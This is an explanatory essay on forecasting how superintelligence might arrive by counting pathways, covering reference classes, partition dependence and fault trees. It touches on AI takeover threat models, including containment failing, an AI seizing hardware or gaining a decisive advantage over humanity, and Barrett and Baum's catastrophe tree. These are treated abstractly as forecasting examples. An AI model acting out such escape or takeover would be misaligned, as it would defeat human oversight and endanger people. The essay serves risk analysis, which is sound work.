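# Estimating probabilities about superintelligence by counting pathways

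## What it means to count pathways

Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans across almost all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, so many predictions about it rely on history. One is that it will arrive gradually, because most technologies have. Counting pathways is a rough way to estimate the probability that such a prediction is true. A forecaster lists the proposed pathways to superintelligence, decides which of them would fit the prediction, and applies the *counting rule*, which takes the fraction of listed pathways that fit as the probability.

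A *pathway* here means a described route by which superintelligence, or a stated outcome of it, could come about. The outcome can be quite specific. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, model routes that end in disaster. A more general list comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system roughly as able as the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ask how AI could get from there to superintelligence. They set the finishing line high: a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They describe four pathways:

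- scaling, which means more computing power, larger models and more data;
- paradigm shifts, such as new architectures or new ways of training;
- multi-agent collectives, in which many AGI systems working together achieve what none could alone;
- recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again.

Another prediction is that superintelligence will arrive gradually. Scaling plausibly fits, since performance has often improved fairly predictably as developers added computing power and data. Collectives also fit, on a generous reading, because an operator can enlarge them a few instances at a time. A paradigm shift could bring a jump, and recursive improvement is the usual explanation for how superintelligence could arrive suddenly. Two of the four pathways fit, so the counting rule gives 2/4, or 50%.

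This sorting is only an illustration, and a reader could dispute every line of it. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether progress from scaling will be smooth or spiky, and they think recursive improvement could explode, taper out quickly or do anything in between. They reach their view on speed by argument rather than by counting pathways. With low confidence, they expect AI either to plateau before AGI or to pass relatively smoothly from AGI to weak superintelligence, unless recursive improvement sets off an explosion. They add that progress may happen on all four pathways at once, which a simple count doesn't take into account.

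### Why anyone would count

Forecasters usually begin with past cases. A *reference class* is a set of past cases treated as similar to the one being predicted, and a *base rate* is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. A *reference-class prediction* is a forecast that the new case will turn out as most cases in its class did. In the prediction "Superintelligence will arrive gradually, as most technologies have," the class is technologies and the base rate is the share that arrived gradually.

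Superintelligence has no past cases. The research group Epoch AI works through the same difficulty for AGI in *Grokking semi-informative priors*. If each year so far counts as one trial, and AGI has appeared in none of the last N years, then dividing successes by trials gives 0/N, a zero chance of AGI next year. The estimate would still be zero the year after, however close engineers were to building it. Widening the reference class to all technologies produces a usable number, but someone then has to argue that superintelligence belongs in the same class as technologies like dishwashers and railways. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects inductive estimates of existential risk from AI because they lack a reference class.

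Counting pathways avoids the problem because it requires only a list of pathways, not a history of past cases. The resulting fraction is a share of the possibilities people have thought of, while a base rate is a share of things that happened. A set of fifty past technologies provides fifty observations, but DeepMind's four pathways are only ideas, and someone could add a fifth in an afternoon. The 50% in the example is therefore much weaker evidence than a base rate of 50% would be, though the two are easy to confuse.

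The case for counting pathways anyway is that people have to make decisions that depend on these probabilities. A government that spends nearly all its preparation money on a slow arrival of superintelligence is acting as if a fast one is unlikely, even if no official writes down the odds. Perhaps a crude estimate that everyone can inspect is better than an unstated one.

Not everyone accepts that decisions need a probability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. They point out that defence planners develop responses to a contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is, and that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given action would change that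 chance. Their argument seems right about whether to prepare. It is less convincing about how much to prepare, because money spent on one scenario can't be spent on another, and the sensible split depends partly on how likely each scenario is.

Even a defender of counting would adjust the 50% in light of other evidence. The number makes most sense as a *prior*, the probability before a given piece of evidence is taken into account. The probability afterwards is the *posterior*. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, published by Coefficient Giving (the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy), forecasts AGI in this way. It draws a starting probability from four reference classes, and the forecaster can then raise or lower it based on more specific considerations. A prior of 50% can be a strong claim. The report criticises one standard formula for assuming a 50% chance of success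 on the first trial, which its author considers implausibly high and which inflates the resulting estimates for AGI.

### Laplace's fraction

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all possible cases. This is the first principle in his *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). His second principle adds that the cases must be equally possible, by which he meant that we are "equally undecided about" them. The underlying rule, now called the *principle of indifference*, gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another.

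Laplace used a coin to show how much the answer can depend on that condition. He considered the chance of throwing heads at least once in two throws. There are four equally possible results (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads, tails-tails), and three of them include a head, so the answer is 3/4. His older contemporary Jean d'Alembert argued that if the first throw is heads, nobody needs to throw again, which leaves three cases: heads at once, tails then heads, and tails twice. Two of the three include a head, so d'Alembert's answer was 2/3. Laplace accepted the three cases but objected to treating them as equally probable, since heads at once has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. Adding the probabilities of the two cases that include a head gives 1/2 + 1/4, which is 3/4.

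The symmetry of a coin's two faces settles how to count its outcomes. Pathways to superintelligence have no such symmetry to settle whether "paradigm shifts" is one case or several that DeepMind's researchers happened to put under one heading. The fraction depends on the answer. This is *partition dependence*, the change in a probability when the same possibilities are divided differently, and it is the central difficulty of the method.

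A *partition* divides all possibilities into cases of which exactly one is true, such as the four possible results of two coin tosses. DeepMind's four pathways are not a partition as they stand, because more than one can be true. Possibly none is, since Genewein and colleagues say that their mapping is likely incomplete. Forecasters commonly deal with incompleteness by adding a *catch-all*, a case that covers every possibility nobody has described. A catch-all is awkward to count because it is hard to say whether an undescribed pathway would be gradual.

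Another of Laplace's principles shows what the counting rule takes for granted. To find the probability of a future event that might have several causes, multiply the probability of each cause by the probability of the event given that cause, then add the products. Suppose for the moment that exactly one of the four pathways will be the one that leads to superintelligence. Then

P(gradual) = the sum, over the four pathways, of P(pathway) × P(gradual, given that pathway).

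The counting rule sets every P(pathway) to 1/4. It also sets P(gradual, given that pathway) to 1 for scaling and for collectives, and to 0 for paradigm shifts and for recursive improvement. The sum is 1/4 + 0 + 1/4 + 0 = 1/2. So the rule assumes that the pathways are equally likely and, separately, that knowing the pathway settles the question of speed. The second assumption gets less attention, and it may well be the worse one in this example. The 1 for scaling should be lower if scaling might turn out spiky, and the 0 for recursive improvement should probably be higher if that improvement might taper out. These corrections could happen to cancel, leaving the answer near 50%.

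### Who counts and who only lists

Researchers who publish lists of pathways rarely intend them as a basis for calculating probabilities, though the lists can look that way. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on why AI agents need predictable environments, gives the same four pathways as the DeepMind researchers and describes them as the ones the literature converges on. It uses them to outline the subject and doesn't derive probabilities from their number. It also cites the DeepMind paper for the list, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent evidence that there are four pathways.

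*60+ Possible Futures* is a brainstormed collection of scenarios that asks readers how likely they think each one is. It offers to add any scenario that seems at least 0.01% likely and does not substantially overlap with the others. Applying the counting rule to sixty such entries would give each a probability of 1/60, or about 1.7%. That is about 170 times the estimated probability of a scenario that only just qualified, so the list is unsuitable for estimating probabilities by counting.

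Other authors do calculate a probability from a list, but by multiplying rather than counting. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, name ten things that must all go right for AGI to do most human work cheaply by 2043. They estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The estimates range from 16% to 95%, and their product is 0.4%. Pathways to superintelligence are different, because any one of them might be enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they defend their estimates against that worry. Counting pathways has a different bias, because it favours whichever outcome people have described in more ways.

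Some arguments about superintelligence derive a probability from the relative number of possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the general form: if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. Its example is the goals a superintelligence might end up with, which are possibilities in a vast imagined space. Counting four headings in a research paper is rather different from counting possibilities in such a space.

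The nearest match on speed of arrival is a 2008 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. He makes what he calls an antiprediction. *Antiprediction*, by Nesov, Yudkowsky and colleagues, defines this as a confident statement that sounds startling but stays close to a prior of maximum ignorance. Yudkowsky supposes an AI that improves itself explosively, running on two-gigahertz processors. He argues that the range from 10^15 to 10^19 sequential operations is a small target when measured in powers of ten, so the process will probably take fewer operations than that or more. This means less than a week or more than a century, and in the slow case some faster AI would get there first. He gives no percentage, but his scale runs from the shortest physically meaningful time to the age of the universe, about sixty powers of ten. If each were equally likely,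 the four in his range would get around 7%.

Yudkowsky calls this a naive version of the argument, and he already assumes the explosive kind of AI, which the DeepMind list treats as one of several possibilities. The comparison is still useful because he spreads his uncertainty evenly over durations instead of pathways, and this makes arrival over years or decades unlikely, when it looked about as likely as not in the four-pathway count.

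Nobody appears to have published the counting rule for pathways to superintelligence. This report reconstructs the argument from Laplace's fraction, the principle of indifference and lists that researchers have drawn up for other purposes. It would be unfair to attribute the argument to any of the people named above. It is still worth reconstructing because people can easily use the rule in conversation. Anyone who says "most of the ways this could happen are gradual" and means it as a statement of probability has used it.

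### The steps in order

Somebody who wants to make such an estimate, or to check one, has six things to do.

1. State the prediction. "Gradually" needs a starting point and a length of time, or there is no telling which pathways fit.
2. List the pathways, with a catch-all for the ones nobody has described.
3. Weight them. Equal weights give the plain counting rule, and evidence for or against a pathway is a reason to depart from them.
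4. Combine them into one probability, allowing for pathways that can happen together or help each other along.
5. Test the division by splitting some entries and merging others. If "paradigm shifts" becomes three entries, two pathways out of six fit and 50% turns into about 33%, so the original figure owed a lot to the headings.
6. Report the result together with the list, the weights and the sorting, so that a reader who thinks scaling will be spiky can change that one judgement and redo the sum.

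## Stating the prediction and choosing its reference class

The prediction "Superintelligence will arrive gradually, as most technologies have" is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't define "gradually." If AI went from the ability of a median human to superintelligence in eighteen months, one person might call that sudden, while another might call it gradual because test scores rose a little every month. To be checkable, the prediction needs a measure (what is supposed to rise gradually), a threshold (how big a step counts as a jump) and a date on which someone will judge it.

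AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technologies in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020), which provides a usable threshold. It measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a machine's performance had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new model now reaches 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years, calls jumps of ten to a hundred years moderate, and calls anything bigger large.

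With that threshold, the prediction could read:

> From the first AGI up to and including the first superintelligence, no new AI system will be more than ten years ahead of the previous trend on a named set of cognitive tests. If nobody has built a superintelligence by the end of 2045, the prediction is void.

Without the second sentence, a world that never got superintelligence would count as a success for the prediction.

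This version still permits a very fast arrival, because AI Impacts compares each step with the trend before it, and progress along an already steep trend doesn't count as a jump. In the extreme case of land speed records, progress went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, yet no record was more than ten years ahead of a linear trend across all the records. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare needs a different prediction, such as "At least five years will pass between the first AGI and the first superintelligence." Both predictions are fair readings of "gradually", and either could come true without the other.

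Whether progress looks sudden also depends on what is measured. In AI Impacts' results, written up in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but they were not clearly any progress in cost-effectiveness. The paper also describes how aeroplanes improved in speed and range for years, but had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. When that happened in 1919, the record jumped by more than a century's progress. Similarly, if a company can replace a research team only once its AI systems stop making one particular kind of mistake, test scores might rise smoothly while research output jumps.

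### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have seen sudden jumps in progress, from sources including a Facebook question, a Quora question, a public bounty and Google Images searches for abrupt graphs. The researchers then pursued cases for which they could find data. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* states that they had no formal procedure for choosing cases, because they wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they tend to happen. They ended up with 38 trends from 21 areas, including bridge spans, book production, syphilis deaths and the strength of explosives.

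| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one (of 38) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any jump of ten years or more | 20 | 53% |
| Large (a hundred years or more) | 15 | 39% |
| Large and robust | 12 | 32% |

"Robust" means that a researcher judged the new point to be a clear departure from a well-established trend. Both that judgment and the choice of the trend's shape are subjective. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one fits the accelerating curve that naval ships had been following.

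Whether most technologies arrived gradually depends on which jumps count. Of the 38 trends, 18 were gradual, fewer than half, if any jump of ten years disqualifies a trend, and 26, or 68%, were gradual if only large, robust jumps do. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat the share with jumps as a rough upper bound, and the gradual share among technologies in general is probably higher. However, they studied some trends over fairly short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. A later count by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, also suggests that most technologies arrived gradually. He finds "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guesses that a third of those would prove large and robust on closer study, which would make 4 in 50, or 8%.

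None of these percentages is tied to a date. The 32% is the share of trends with a large, robust jump at some point in the history the researchers examined, which for the heights of structures begins before the pyramids. Grace also gives the rate of such jumps, about 0.1% per year for an average trend or roughly 1% over a decade, and the share of all progress that came in them, about 14%. The share of progress is arguably the closest fit to the prediction, because the question is whether one particular level of ability, superintelligence, will come in a jump. The same data would make the probability of a gradual arrival 86% using the share of progress, 99% for any given decade using the yearly rate, and 68% using the share of trends.

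### The reference class problem

The choice of reference class also matters within those 38 trends. Two are about AI, the ratings of chess programs and the error rates of image-recognition systems, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. Sixteen are what Grace calls product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, and they averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Someone who classes superintelligence with the AI trends has reason to expect a smooth arrival, although Grace says two trends aren't many, while someone who sees it as an impressive product feature has reason to expect jumps.

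The *reference class problem* is that every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, so its probability seems to depend on how somebody classifies it. David Manheim's *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) uses the example of Kim Jong Un's chances of staying alive. One could look at North Korean men of his age, whose life expectancy is 68, or at his family, where his brother died at 46 and his grandfather at 82. A better class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi died after giving up his nuclear programme, but Kim is its only member. Classes that match the event more closely tend to have fewer members.

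Philosophers have mostly seen the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it affects every interpretation of probability that can guide decisions. Laplace's definition needs a set of equally possible cases, and somebody has to choose the set. If a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, it depends on which evidence one includes. If it is a physical tendency of a kind of set-up, it depends on which kind one chooses, because the same set-up belongs to many kinds. The problem doesn't arise if probabilities are personal opinions that only have to be consistent, but Hájek objects that this view leaves it unclear why anyone should act on those opinions.

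Hájek's solution is to make conditional probability the basic notion. A sudden arrival then has one probability given that superintelligence is a new technology and another given that it is a new kind of intelligent species. The two don't conflict, and there is no single probability of a sudden arrival apart from such conditions. Hájek concedes that this still doesn't tell anyone which probability to act on. Counting pathways instead of past cases doesn't avoid the problem either, since the forecaster must also choose the list of pathways.

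### The 2010 dispute

The problem came up in a 2010 dispute on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. A contributor called taw argued for dismissing the singularity, a word some people there used for an explosion of AI self-improvement. Taw put it in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". Every past belief in that class had supposedly failed, which gives a base rate of 0%.

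Commenters responded with other reference classes. One suggested enormous changes in society, which have happened many times. Another suggested things scientists had said would never be possible, such as flying machines. A third put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and gave that class a success rate of zero.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, calls this game "reference class tennis". Taking the *outside view* means forecasting from similar past cases and setting aside the details of the present one. He describes three ways of doing it for self-improving AI:

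- taw's class of failed prophecies, which implies that nothing much will happen;
- the economist Robin Hanson's class of past accelerations in growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry), which implies that the whole economy will speed up again, doubling every week or two;
- a class Yudkowsky offers half in protest, containing the origin of life and the start of human design, which implies that anyone who expects things to carry on roughly as before will look foolish.

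Whatever happens, somebody can say afterwards that it was obviously like the origin of life, or like farming, or like the apocalypse of Daniel.

Yudkowsky then argues that the outside view works when the past cases are as similar to the new case as they are to each other, with similar forces at work in each. His example is students who planned to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, actually finished one day before, and said when asked that they usually finished one day before. A forecaster who ignores a student's new plan and predicts "one day before" will do well, because the new essay is much like the earlier ones. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI is nowhere near meeting this condition.

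AI Impacts' 38 trends meet this standard in one respect. The class is so mixed, with pyramids, syphilis deaths and superconductors, that a graph of AI test scores would hardly stand out. The requirement of similar forces is harder to satisfy, because none of those technologies did the research that produced its own successor. How much weight the trends deserve therefore depends on how much recursive improvement matters, which was the original point of dispute.

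Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the argument with a single projection, and had spent years engaging with the details. He sees inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. He cares more about how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are, and he doubted that "intelligence" and "self-improving" had much of a track record. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson doesn't usually try to close off discussion, but maintained that this post had. Yudkowsky's condition for trusting base rates seems right, and taw's class fails it badly, because religious prophecies and engineering forecasts go wrong for different reasons. But Hanson's point still holds, since anyone who sets base rates aside has to rely on a theory of how AI will develop, and such theories also have a track record.

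Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI Impacts' study, later complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people used the phrase "outside view" for almost anything, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey, correcting for a suspected bias and finding an idea too weird. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, so methods with little evidence behind them benefit from the good reputation of one that has some. He advises dropping the phrase and naming the method. One reviewer of the post thought this far too absolute and said the slogan had tended to make conversations worse. The reviewer's milder version was to stop and ask what one means by the phrase. Kokotajlo called that very sensible but stood by his own advice.

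He distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which is similar but can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, Hanson's four accelerations and Yudkowsky's two great transitions are analogies. The phrase "as most technologies have" is also an analogy, unless the speaker can say which technologies and how many.

### Using several classes

The usual advice is to consult several reference classes instead of defending one. Manheim recommends this, but adds in the comments that weighting the classes matters less than having a model of what drives the outcome. In a tournament on forecasting share prices, other forecasters built models from historical prices, while he took his probabilities from the options market and says he beat them easily. Nothing like an options market exists for superintelligence. The general problem of choosing between outside views also remains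 open, and one commenter offered $100 to anybody who could solve it.

Zach Freitas-Groff carried out a large exercise of this kind in 2023. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looks for base rates for two outcomes of superhuman AI. One is human extinction. The other is the share of the resources otherwise available to humans that AI would control, which needn't be bad for people. These are his figures for extinction within fifty years:

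| Reference class | Lowest and highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Serious defects in products | about 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

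For control of resources, he drops the known threats and the product defects from the reference class and adds governments and corporations, which are arguably more intelligent than any individual.

No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the second row has zero past successes, the same problem that arose in forecasts of AGI. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a prior that acts like half a success (here, an extinction) and half a failure. After 99 harmless inventions, for example, the next would have a 0.5/100, or 0.5%, chance of causing extinction. He notes that the answer depends heavily on that prior.

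He weights the estimates equally by default, gives less weight to ones that largely repeat each other, and occasionally departs from equal weights when his intuition is strong enough. Across classes, he gives the most weight to the species class, the second most to the known threats, and far less to the others.

Depending on how one interprets and combines the classes, the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means from about 0.03% to 4%. The share of resources that AI would control ranges from 5% to 60%, with means from about 16% to 26%. The gap between the two outcomes surprised him. He thinks the exercise shows that extinction is not a far-fetched worry, but also that most reference classes don't support a probability above 50%.

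He calls the work rough, and some of the figures can't be right as they stand, because an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers it averages. The geometric mean for AI systems so far, 0.139%, is above the highest estimate in its class. In the resources half, the arithmetic mean for AI's share of the economy is 30.5%, below the stated minimum of 34.3%. The means for the species class are also inconsistent, with 6.69% and 0.524% in the summary but 8.24% and 0.907% in the detailed section. These problems don't change the broad picture, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

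The reference class problem is also easiest to see in the species class, where the same extinctions give different base rates depending on which species count as the newcomers. About half of all megafauna (large animals) went extinct shortly after humans arrived, so if the class is "humans", the base rate is 50%. Freitas-Groff also considers the eight great ape species, of which only humans are known to have caused extinctions, and divides by eight to get 6.25%. For all 450 or so primate species, he divides by 450 to get 0.11%.

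The same history contains some evidence on why speed matters. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of megafauna died out, compared with 11% to 26% in Eurasia and Africa.

### Averaging the classes

A forecaster with several base rates has to combine them, and the method can matter more than the data. The arithmetic mean of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is 18.8%, and nearly all of that comes from the first figure. Freitas-Groff instead takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three odds are 1, 0.067 and 0.0011. The cube root of their product is 0.042, which converts back to a probability of 4.0%. Very small estimates lower this mean sharply, and a single zero would make it zero, so Freitas-Groff first replaces any zero with the next-lowest value.

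With his full set of estimates and weights, the arithmetic mean for the species class is 6.69%, nearly thirteen times the geometric mean of 0.524%. Across all the classes, the arithmetic mean is 3.75%, more than a hundred times the geometric mean of 0.032%.

Whether the geometric or arithmetic mean is better depends on what the weights represent. If the estimates are several noisy attempts to measure one quantity, there is a good case for the geometric mean, because it stops one high guess from dominating. If each weight is the probability that a given class is the right one, the arithmetic mean follows from Laplace's rule for an event with several possible causes. The second interpretation seems more natural here, because people who compare AI to a new species and people who compare it to a new product disagree about what kind of thing it is, and taking the geometric mean of their estimates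 doesn't settle who is right.

The arithmetic mean also makes it fairly easy to see what a disagreement is about. A forecaster might be 80% sure that superintelligence belongs with past technologies, and use the 86% chance of gradual arrival from AI Impacts' data for that class. The other 20% goes to Yudkowsky's class of great transitions, where for simplicity the chance of gradual arrival is zero. The forecaster's overall probability of gradual arrival is then 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 0, or about 69%. Somebody who thinks like Yudkowsky would accept the calculation but say that the 80% should be much lower.

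## Listing the pathways

The forecaster who gave 80% to past technologies and 20% to great transitions assumed that superintelligence belongs to exactly one of the two. Anyone who counts pathways similarly assumes that exactly one pathway on the list will happen. The pathways therefore have to be *exclusive*, so that no two can both happen, and *exhaustive*, so that they cover everything that could happen. A list that meets both conditions is called a partition.

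Suppose someone divides tomorrow's weather into rain, wind and sunshine and gives each a probability of 1/3. Adding the first two gives a 2/3 chance of rain or wind, which is too high because rain and wind often come together. If they always did, the chance would be 1/3. The list also leaves out a dry, cloudy day without wind, and any probability given to such a day has to be taken from the other three.

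Some arguments work even if the list of pathways isn't a partition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that having several possible paths to superintelligence makes its eventual arrival more likely, according to *SRG 4*, a reading group's notes on his book *Superintelligence* (2014). One reader objected that the paths are few and not independent, which weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Overlap is a bigger problem for estimates of how superintelligence will arrive, because those depend on each path's share of the list.

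### Lists whose members overlap

Bostrom's book names five paths: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain into software), enhancement of human biology, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. The reading group's notes describe emulation and biological enhancement as likely to succeed after enough incremental progress, and organisations as already improving gradually. The AI path is less clear and may be discontinuous. At least three of the five paths, or 60%, are therefore gradual.

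But most of these paths probably end in machine superintelligence anyway. Enhanced humans would do better AI research, and work on brain emulation would probably lead to AI that borrows some of the brain's design. *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* shows these connections as arrows between the paths. A commenter there quotes Bostrom's argument that a brain implant powerful enough to matter would have to take over most of the brain's work, which "just takes us back to the AI path". So many of the futures behind that 60% end with a step that might be sudden.

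Bostrom's list also covers a broader category than most forecasters are trying to predict. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* explains that he counts any intellect that greatly outperforms humans at nearly everything, so a sufficiently enhanced human would qualify. Someone predicting when an AI system will arrive should treat human enhancement as a way to speed up AI rather than as a separate pathway.

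Bostrom's 2014 article in The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, also lists five paths, but the list is different. Three are kinds of AI (loosely modelled on the brain, derived from mathematical principles, or found by brute computing force), and the other two are brain emulation and human enhancement. AI makes up three of the five paths here, compared with one in the book, though nothing suggests that Bostrom had changed his mind about AI.

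Google DeepMind's four pathways avoid some of this, since they all start from AGI and lead to an AI system. They still overlap, and Genewein and colleagues write that they "are not mutually exclusive and may happen in parallel". Progress on one pathway may also boost the others, so that the gains compound.

The headings also overlap in places. Running millions of copies of a human-level system appears under both scaling and collectives. In one form of recursive improvement, AI agents specialise, which frees up resources that they reinvest in a larger group. Genewein and colleagues call the difference between this and an ordinary collective subtle. An AI research group that discovered a new architecture and then ran a million copies of the result on more hardware would arguably have taken all four pathways.

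The AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala is equally open about overlap. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

- a hardware overhang, in which a new algorithm suddenly makes use of plentiful computing power;
- a speed explosion, in which machines design ever faster machines;
- an intelligence explosion, in which they design ever smarter ones;
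- a gradual handover, in which people give AI systems more and more responsibility.

He points out that an overhang could set off a speed explosion, which could feed an intelligence explosion, and that an AI which had gained power gradually might still make itself far more powerful later. These connections don't weaken his reply to critics who think AI risk depends on a long series of events all happening. He argues that there are several routes, "any one of which could lead to disaster", in the words of Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). But it would be a mistake to infer a 25% chance of a gradual handover from its being one of four items on the list.

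### Grids that cover everything

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* proposes exhaustive taxonomies as a way to map a future that nobody can know directly. One way to build such a taxonomy is to choose headings that leave no gaps and cross them in a grid. (Some philosophers get a similar completeness from logic, by deriving "survival stories" from the ways an argument for doom could fail.)

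*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) presents a grid of this kind. It classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous by stage (before or after deployment) and by cause (someone's deliberate act, a mistake, the environment, or the system's own changes to itself). Very little can fall outside the eight resulting cells, because "environment" includes miscellaneous external causes.

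The cells overlap. Yampolskiy concedes that dangerous properties might enter at both stages. He adds that most types of problem could go in several categories, and that he put each where it seemed most likely to occur. For self-improving AI, he finds the line between before and after deployment very blurry.

The cells also differ greatly in likelihood. One contains recursive self-improvement from a "seed" AI, which Yampolskiy considers one of the most likely routes to superintelligence. Another contains a cosmic ray flipping the one bit responsible for a system's friendliness, which he calls highly unlikely. The counting rule would give both cells 12.5%. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that Yampolskiy's framework aims to cover all the paths regardless of their likelihood, so he isn't to blame for this result. A similar grid in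 *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) keeps the two stages but has only two causes, deliberate acts and mistakes, so the rule would give each of its four cells 25%.

It is often hard to list pathways that cover every possibility without overlapping. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected published classifications of AI risk. The 2026 version of their database holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They found that many classifications have overlapping categories in order to be comprehensive, while others are short and leave risks out.

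One of their two taxonomies is close to a partition. It sorts each risk by whether humans or AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and when it occurred. Each question has three possible answers, including "Other", so there are 27 cells, and every risk they could code belongs in exactly one. But about 21% of the coded risks have "Other" as their cause, either because the source was ambiguous or because humans and AI caused the harm together.

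### Fault trees

Unlike a flat list, a *fault tree* can show which events are steps along one route and which are separate routes. It is a diagram with an outcome at the top and the events that could lead to it branching out below. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. Engineers have long used fault trees to study nuclear power plants.

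Barrett and Baum call their fault tree for superintelligence ASI-PATH. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that grew out of recursive self-improvement. Six conditions sit beneath it, and all six must hold:

1. It is possible for self-improvement to produce a superintelligence.
2. Somebody creates a seed AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
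4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Lower levels of the tree subdivide the second, third and fourth conditions. A seed AI could be a novel design, a whole brain emulation or something else, and any of these would be enough. Emulation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model.

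Overlap is not a problem at an OR gate, which only requires that at least one of its events happens. Counting the boxes would still be a bad idea, because their number depends on how much detail the modellers included. Brain emulation is one pathway but has three boxes at the bottom of the tree, while failed attempts to make an AI's goals safe have thirty (three approaches, each with five kinds of failure that could occur in either of two periods).

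In the branch on speed, for example, Barrett and Baum list three mechanisms for a rapid takeoff: more hardware, faster hardware and smarter software. They list the same three for a slow takeoff, so half the entries would be slow whatever the facts about AI. In a footnote, they raise the objection that one of the slow versions is unlikely, since an AI able to take more hardware than its designers intended could probably seize much of the world's supply at once.

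The gates can matter more than the entries. Barrett and Baum consider four types of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI. They are unsure whether safety fails only when all four fail or as soon as one does, so they mark the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure would be 1/16 (about 6%) with an AND gate and 15/16 (about 94%) with an OR gate.

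Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in the model, because many of the quantities are highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have needed much more research than one paper could hold. They want someone to add numbers carefully later. Leaving them out was probably wise, because better estimates of the inputs would not have helped much as long as a single undecided gate could move the answer from 6% to 94%.

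### Repairing an overlapping list

When pathways overlap, a forecaster can ask a question that has only one pathway as its answer. Bostrom writes that nobody knows which path will get to superintelligence first. Asking which comes first works well for separate projects, such as a brain-emulation laboratory competing with an AI company. It works badly for DeepMind's pathways, which are more like ingredients. For those, a forecaster can ask which pathway will contribute most.

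Genewein and colleagues give figures for the growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently algorithms use it. Each year, better hardware has multiplied effective compute by about 1.5, greater spending by 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of about 11. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each factor's contribution can be measured as a share of the total, with 17% from hardware, 38% from spending and 45% from algorithms.

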